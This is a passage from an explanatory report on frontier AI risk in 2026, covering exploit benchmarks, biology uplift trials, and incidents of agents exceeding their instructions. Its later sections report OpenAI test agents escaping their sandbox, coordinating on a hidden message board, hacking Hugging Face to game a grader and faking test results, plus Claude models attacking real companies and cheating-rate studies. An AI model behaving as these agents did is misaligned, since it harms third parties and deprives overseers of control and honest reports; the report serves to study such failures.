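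Fort acknowledges that AISLE's models did not search a whole code base. They received the right piece of code, some background about it and a request to look for security problems, whereas Anthropic's model had to work out which of a great many pieces to examine.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small self-contained pieces of code), and 10 of them have a serious flaw. One model flags all 10 but also flags 30% of the sound functions, so only about one in 300 of its 3,007 reports is real. A second model also flags all 10 but flags just one sound function in 1,000, so about half of its roughly 20 reports are real. Testing each model on a single flawed function would not reveal this difference, because both would recognise the flaw.

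AISLE's own follow-up suggests that several of the small models were like the first one. After a reader complained, Fort gave six of them the FreeBSD code with the flaw fixed, three times each. They recognised that it was safe in only 6 of 18 attempts. One model was right every time, and three were wrong every time, inventing technical reasons why the repaired code was still vulnerable.

Fort replies that a good system makes up for this by narrowing the search beforehand and checking the reports afterwards. AISLE has some basis for saying so, since it had used a range of models to report 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which secures much of the internet's traffic. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes another replication attempt besides AISLE's, and notes that neither casts doubt on how well Mythos performs overall.

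If Fort is right, Anthropic's model is less special, and attackers can also build such systems around cheap models that nobody can withdraw. That would weaken the case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but it would make AI models as a group look more dangerous.

### What the reports were worth

*Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a test of Mythos Preview on curl, a file-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and televisions. People had already searched curl's code thoroughly, and other AI tools had led its developers to fix between 200 and 300 bugs in the previous 8 to 10 months. Someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on the code and sent Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of review, his team concluded that one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four,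 three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He also wrote that AI tools in general were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which had not used them would probably find a huge number of problems if they did. His experience is good evidence of what Mythos Preview added to other AI tools on one exceptionally clean program, but not of what it would add on the many programs that nobody has scanned. A single scan may also have missed flaws that the model could find.

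In May Anthropic published figures that partly answered Khlaaf. According to its first update on Glasswing, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these flaws. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

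Maintainers, who know their software best, have been harder to convince. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the low rate of false alarms Anthropic reported. But another 2,096 were still waiting for a fix, and a withdrawn report isn't always false, since the flaw may lie outside what the project promises to protect. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed 202.

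In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep many details secret, because publishing those of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But outsiders then cannot check the largest claims, which makes independent tests more valuable.

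### Tests outside Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, first on self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

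AISI then tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The model started with a foothold inside the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether well-defended systems were at risk.

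Those results were out of date within weeks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, which AISI tested in May, completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

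Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran *ExploitGym*, a much larger test of the ability that worried Anthropic most. They collected 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel. For each one, they showed the model the flaw and gave it two hours to turn it into a working attack that ran unauthorised code. They then repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on.

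| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Working exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Marcus was right that the defences matter a great deal. They stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. But 45 working attacks against software with its normal protections is a large number when most other models managed none. Mythos Preview's 157 successes out of 898 flaws are also more impressive than they sound, because many of the flaws probably can't lead to this kind of attack. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI they thought 60% to 70% could, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the exploitable ones.

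The models sometimes broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this on 69 further targets and GPT-5.5 on 90. Wang and colleagues did not count these break-ins as successes. For anyone worried about attacks, they matter at least as much as the ones that were counted, because the models had to find a flaw as well as exploit it.

ExploitGym is not fully independent. Academics designed it, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, and the researchers ran Mythos Preview with Anthropic's help. This is less worrying because the results did not favor only Anthropic. GPT-5.5 produced 22 exploits for the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest part, while Mythos Preview produced 12. Anthropic's two other models did poorly.

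Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brings most of this evidence together and reaches different answers for the two skills. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests too easy to separate them.

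Epoch was much less sure that the model was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million worth of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch thinks the new model's advantage in this area is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Schneier may therefore be right about finding vulnerabilities, but this doesn't weaken the evidence about exploits, which is stronger.

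Stenberg had noticed that AI tools found only familiar kinds of mistake in curl. But in July Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, discovered an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure that strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

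The attack endangered nobody because HAWK was not yet in use, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. This was close to the ideal outcome for defenders. But the attack also means that $100,000 may now buy expertise that very few people have, and a government or a rich criminal group could easily afford that.

### Attacks in the world

A model can do well on all of these tests without ever being used in a real attack. The best documentation of real attacks comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own customers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which the company published in November 2025, describes a group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated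 that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

The attackers broke into only a small number of those 30 targets. Claude also hindered them at times by reporting passwords that didn't work and secrets that turned out to be public. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The thefts did real damage, but the victims may have paid far less than the criminal demanded.

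Neither case shows how well the attackers would have done without AI. Both groups could presumably still have attacked somebody, though perhaps fewer organisations at once. A company's reports also cover only the customers it catches, and nobody can write a similar report about people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks by late 2025, but that nobody had reported an attack carried out entirely by AI. They could not say whether attackers or defenders were benefiting more. The Hugging Face intrusion has since shown that newer agents can break into a company's servers without an attacker directing them.

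The 2025 attackers used models older than Claude Opus 4.6, which produced only 15 exploits in ExploitGym and none against standard defences. The attackers still did harm, because many organisations have weaknesses that don't require a sophisticated exploit. A cheap agent that has average skills and can run continuously may therefore be enough for a good deal of ordinary crime.

Sceptics also had a fair point in the spring. As Epoch mentions, no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which is not far behind Mythos Preview on many tests. This may be because attackers face other obstacles, or because the released product helps them much less than the model in the tests, which ran with its safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an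 exploit in the rest. However, a real attacker would disguise their requests, which the researchers did not try to do.

### What defenders gained

Defenders have used the same abilities on a much larger scale than any known attacker. By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

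Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it, and fixing is slower. When Anthropic published its May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic reasonably explained that the reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down.

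Companies that fix their own code can patch it faster. In three weeks, customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That model was already on general sale, so defenders did not need Mythos Preview for this.

When Garrity looked, Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had sent fewer than a tenth of them to the people who could fix them. Garrity noticed that 18 of the flaws in the ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had evidently found them independently. The unreported flaws are a risk because an attacker with a similar model could find them just as easily.

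The new models may well have reduced the danger for a big company with its own security team, but they have probably increased it for a small hospital that can't quickly replace its old software. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models have raised or lowered the overall risk. The recorded damage up to late 2025 was limited, and later counts of discovered flaws are little help in estimating how many attacks succeeded. The tests do show that the best models of spring 2026 had a serious ability to build exploits, which models from a few months earlier barely had.

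### How researchers measure help with biology

In biology, the central question is whether a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers try to measure this uplift with randomised trials. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use an AI model. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in results is probably due to the model. The internet-only group provides the baseline needed to estimate marginal risk.

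How much a model helps depends heavily on the task, and written plans are the easiest to test. In January 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written questions about the steps in making a biological threat, and half of the participants had GPT-4. Those with the model scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that volunteers who used Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, and Anthropic's groups were small, so the difference between their results is only a rough sign of progress.

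Testing models with expert-level questions is even easier, since no volunteers need to spend days on them. In 2025 Jasper Götting, Pedro Medeiros and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

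Models can pass some of this knowledge on to beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., early 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, perhaps because beginners don't know what to ask or talk the model out of a correct answer.

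### From good answers to laboratory work

The largest randomised trial of physical laboratory work had a much less alarming result (Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of the time.

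Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only an enormous effect on completing the whole sequence, so the researchers also combined the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62, which would mean they more than doubled it. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out that they gave some help.

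Even modest help could matter if it applied at every stage. Suppose a project has four stages, and AI makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four rises by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of such a rise in the number of people who finished, but only nine finished, which is too few to confirm it or rule it out.

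The difference between exams and laboratory work is a good explanation for the gap between these results and the test scores, which resembles the gap between Anthropic's search and AISLE's. An exam question, like a flawed function cut out of a program, comes with the problem already identified. In a laboratory, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for a model to help, and then do the work by hand. A written answer conveys little of the skill that comes only from practice, which biologists call tacit knowledge.

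The trial also studied only beginners. A trained biologist who lacks one speciality already has the practical skills and may need the kind of knowledge that models supply. Such biologists are far fewer than beginners, but each might gain more from a model. Even then, making a weapon would take more than success in a laboratory.

### Safeguards before proof

Developers tightened their safeguards before anyone had shown that a model helps people in a laboratory. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters on biology and better protection for the model's weights. It said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, though it had not established that it was. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe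 biological harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same that year.

Adding the filters is a reasonable precaution, though it can look like another piece of self-promotion. Hong's trial took place in the summer of 2025 and was published the following February, so a company that waited for such a result would have sold the model for months before learning whether it was safe. Unnecessary filters would irritate some biologists and slow some legitimate research, while leaving out necessary ones could lead to an epidemic. The decision to add them therefore shows only that the company couldn't rule out real uplift, and shouldn't count as evidence that the model provides it.

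The delay also leaves the biological evidence out of date. By December 2026 the models in the laboratory trial were well over a year old, so its result can't be treated as a finding about current ones. Current models may not give large uplift in the laboratory either, because better answers might leave the practical obstacles in place. But agents that can look at a photograph of an experiment and ask the right questions might remove some of those obstacles. Finding out would require repeating the trial.

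Computer security has the opposite problem, because the tests are quick but the models outgrow them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and restored access on 1 July after an interruption for US export controls, according to a notice reproduced in Willison (2026). Epoch considered Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the tasks would be more than four times as long by December, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well ahead of that trend. Open-weight models are also improving. AISI found that one from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a Claude model released five months earlier, though it could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump.

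Mythos Preview produced 45 exploits against defended software, and the best models can now do at least as well, because later models are very unlikely to have lost the ability. Beginners using mid-2025 models did not outperform those using the internet, but newer models might help them more. AI may still add little to biological risk in December 2026, but the argument for this rests mainly on the difficulty of laboratory work, and no recent measurement confirms it.

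## Whether current models act against their developers' instructions

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best-documented case of models going beyond their instructions. Unlike misuse, it did not require anyone who wanted to do harm, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out about it. Amodei's forecast about a swarm starts from this incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into one program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to see what the models were capable of.

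Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a place on an internal system to leave each other messages, got out of the test environment, and searched the internet for anything that might help them pass.

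On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material about the test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew who was responsible.

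The agents meanwhile spent six more days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July. The company linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The company paused some training afterwards, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

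OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents used an internal service so heavily that it failed. The staff who repaired it did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed.

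According to OpenAI's later account, the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, although early reports had suggested that the stolen information raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

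### What the outside investigators found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, working as a METR contractor, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They obtained more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The records include the reasoning the models write before they act, which is the basis for statements about what the agents "believed" or "wanted".

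OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

No agent warned a human. METR searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting the problem was not their task, or that they had no way to report it, though they hadn't looked for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board, which only other agents read.

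The agents understood their instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. When another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, an agent that was probably involved in the hacking itself vetoed the email as manipulative.

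The investigators used AI to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or get access to it, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The agents also faked results in at least 96 records of their own work, about 7% of the total. All the fakes that the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and they were meant to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide anything from people, which is evidence that they were not carrying out a secret plan against their developer.

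The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed a list of seven questions, and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

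They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. The number of agents is fairly reliable because it comes largely from the message board and simple searches of the records. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less reliable because it depends on an AI model's judgement of other agents' reasoning.

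### Milder incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, across three incidents. Claude was doing exercises in which it had to break into a fictional company and find a flag. The instructions said it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

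The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued anyway. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

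Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website. It had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the software within about an hour. The third model, which Anthropic was still testing internally, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

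Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for a model that had false information about its surroundings and stopped when it discovered the truth, but it is a generous description of Opus 4.7. Anthropic is also somewhat reassured that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents in different circumstances are not a proper comparison.

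Government testers had the same problem. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) adds that these agents behaved deceptively. The problem is therefore not confined to one company's models or security.

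### Loss of control, careless testing or cheating

Some people consider the Hugging Face intrusion the first real loss of control over an AI system. For 11 days, agents pursued a project that no person had set them, and nobody at OpenAI understood what they were doing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one. The incident was a real lapse in control, but people were able to stop the agents. Hugging Face revoked their access, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests once it found them.

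Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised Anthropic's claims about Mythos, blames poor engineering. She told Booth that software test environments of this kind are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was never properly sealed because it let agents connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, whose systems she used to audit, often have no physical connection to the internet.

OpenAI's findings give her a good deal of support. Its monitoring system reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company later calculated that the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards in hindsight, but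 the findings suggest that ordinary precautions could have prevented most of the harm.

Better security only partly solves the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can fix every weakness a creative AI might find. Isolating agents is also of limited use outside the laboratory, because many customers want agents that can use the internet and their accounts.

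Reward hacking best explains why the agents attacked. The attack was an attempt to learn how to fool the scorer and so pass a test. Such an attack can do damage even if the agents have no hostility toward the target, and even if Seymour is right that models have no goals of their own.

Training may have made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that, during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and weaknesses in their environment. The training reinforced these searches, as it would any method that earned a high score.

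Seeking a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One was reluctant to end its run early but eventually agreed because the group would benefit. OpenAI suspects that training models to work in teams also taught them to cooperate where they should not.

Later experiments show how easily agents can pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated without seeing another agent do so. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even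 when it was labelled as rejected.

These results fit what happened in July. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Testing agents one at a time could easily miss this danger, because an agent that rarely cheats alone may behave much worse in a group.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The three explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If poor isolation was the main cause, companies need better security. If it was reward hacking, they also have to change what training rewards, or the same behavior will appear in products. If the agents had aims that would survive both changes, it would be hard to justify building more capable versions.

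Researchers could run the same agents on tasks they can solve and on impossible tasks that they may abandon without penalty. If the attacks stopped, pressure to pass the test would probably have been the cause. If agents kept breaking into other systems when doing so could not raise their score, reward hacking would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also restore the safeguards one at a time to see how much difference each makes.

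The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI found is some progress. If the figure is accurate, a reduction that large would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, and such a small group might never have got into Hugging Face. But a company may run far more agents in its products than in its tests, so behaviour that is a hundred times rarer could still occur fairly often.

To learn whether agents would resist human control, researchers would have to tell them to stop, or let them discover that someone was about to shut them down. The events of July provide only a little evidence about this. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working, then waited. That is somewhat reassuring, but at least one of them thought the service was overloaded, so it was not knowingly accepting a human decision.

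Training is harder to investigate. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. Developers could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The outside investigators could do none of this in August because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and locked away its weights.

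### How often models cheat

Dramatic incidents are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Nobody knows how many cases went unrecorded, or how many times agents did as they were told, so a rate can't be calculated from the list.

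The AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises and counted how often they took forbidden shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat would stop them, using 22 models and another set of hacking exercises. Strict instructions and a threat of failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more.

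Hacking exercises reward agents for getting around obstacles, so they may encourage cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, uses ordinary tasks instead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, several times each, and averaged the results.

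| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so language models don't inevitably cheat often. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

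The developer's name is nevertheless a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Even Neon and Hydrogen, from the same generation, differed by more than a factor of two. A company's safety policies can't explain these gaps if the same policies covered all three models. Differences in training are a more likely cause. CyberScoop reported that the AI Security Institute, in its July tests, found that more capable models were not more likely to cheat and suspected that training was responsible. But Gray Swan's scores alone aren't enough to determine which part of Google's training made the difference, or whether Neon had less need to cheat because it was better at the tasks.

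An average over 25 scenarios can also hide frequent cheating in one of them. A model would score 0.8% if it never cheated in 24 scenarios and cheated a fifth of the time in the other. Anyone whose work resembled that scenario would have a much less reliable agent than the score suggests. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to score 62.8%, so its cheating was widespread.

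*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on ordinary tasks is a warning of different and more serious behavior, such as attacking another company. There is some evidence for this. An Anthropic study in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low score on minor cheating doesn't show that a model is safe when the stakes are higher.

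GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but tests of its predecessor are a reason for caution. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had simulated every action and switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the two months between the tests, or Gray Swan's ordinary office tasks may not bring it out. Running AISI's simulations on GPT-6.2 Astra would help to settle this.

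A test of this size cannot rule out very rare behaviour. If one run in 10,000 leads to a serious intrusion, 1,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of never producing one. At 30,000 runs, the scale on which OpenAI was working in July, the chance of at least one is about 95%. A single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

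## How much depends on which company builds the model

Gray Swan's results show that one model can cheat almost eighty times as often as another, so a developer's choices affect how its own models behave. For developers to be unusually consequential, though, their choices must also matter more than those of users, rivals and governments. A company's caution achieves little if a rival sells a model with the same dangerous ability a week later, or if anyone can download one within a few months.

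### What developers control

A developer chooses the training data, decides what behaviour to reward, and builds the safeguards. It also decides when to release a model, how well to protect the weights from theft, and what its own staff and agents may do with the model before anyone outside has seen it. Outsiders have the least influence over internal use, because they often don't know the model exists.

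Other people control much of the rest. Chipmakers and governments decide who can buy advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Customers decide whether an agent may use their email or bank accounts. Maintainers write patches, and users decide when to install them. Governments can overrule all of these people, as the United States did in June when its export controls interrupted access to two new Anthropic models. One of them, Fable 5, came back with stricter filters. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Anthropic now sends risky requests, and sometimes ordinary debugging work, to a different model.

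How much one developer matters depends on the type of harm. Accidents add up across everyone's products. Suppose two companies each run half the world's agents, and one company's agents cause 1 serious accident per million tasks while the other's cause 10. If the careless company learns to match the careful one, the average falls from 5.5 to 1, even if neither company has a lead over the other.

Attackers can choose which company's model to use. If one company blocks 99% of harmful requests and an equally capable rival blocks half, a sensible attacker will use the rival's model. Raising the first company's figure to 99.9% would then prevent almost no additional misuse. A careful company can substantially reduce misuse only while its model can do something that less careful companies' models can't.

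### The lead at the top

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch's estimate, the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equaled a little over four months of progress.

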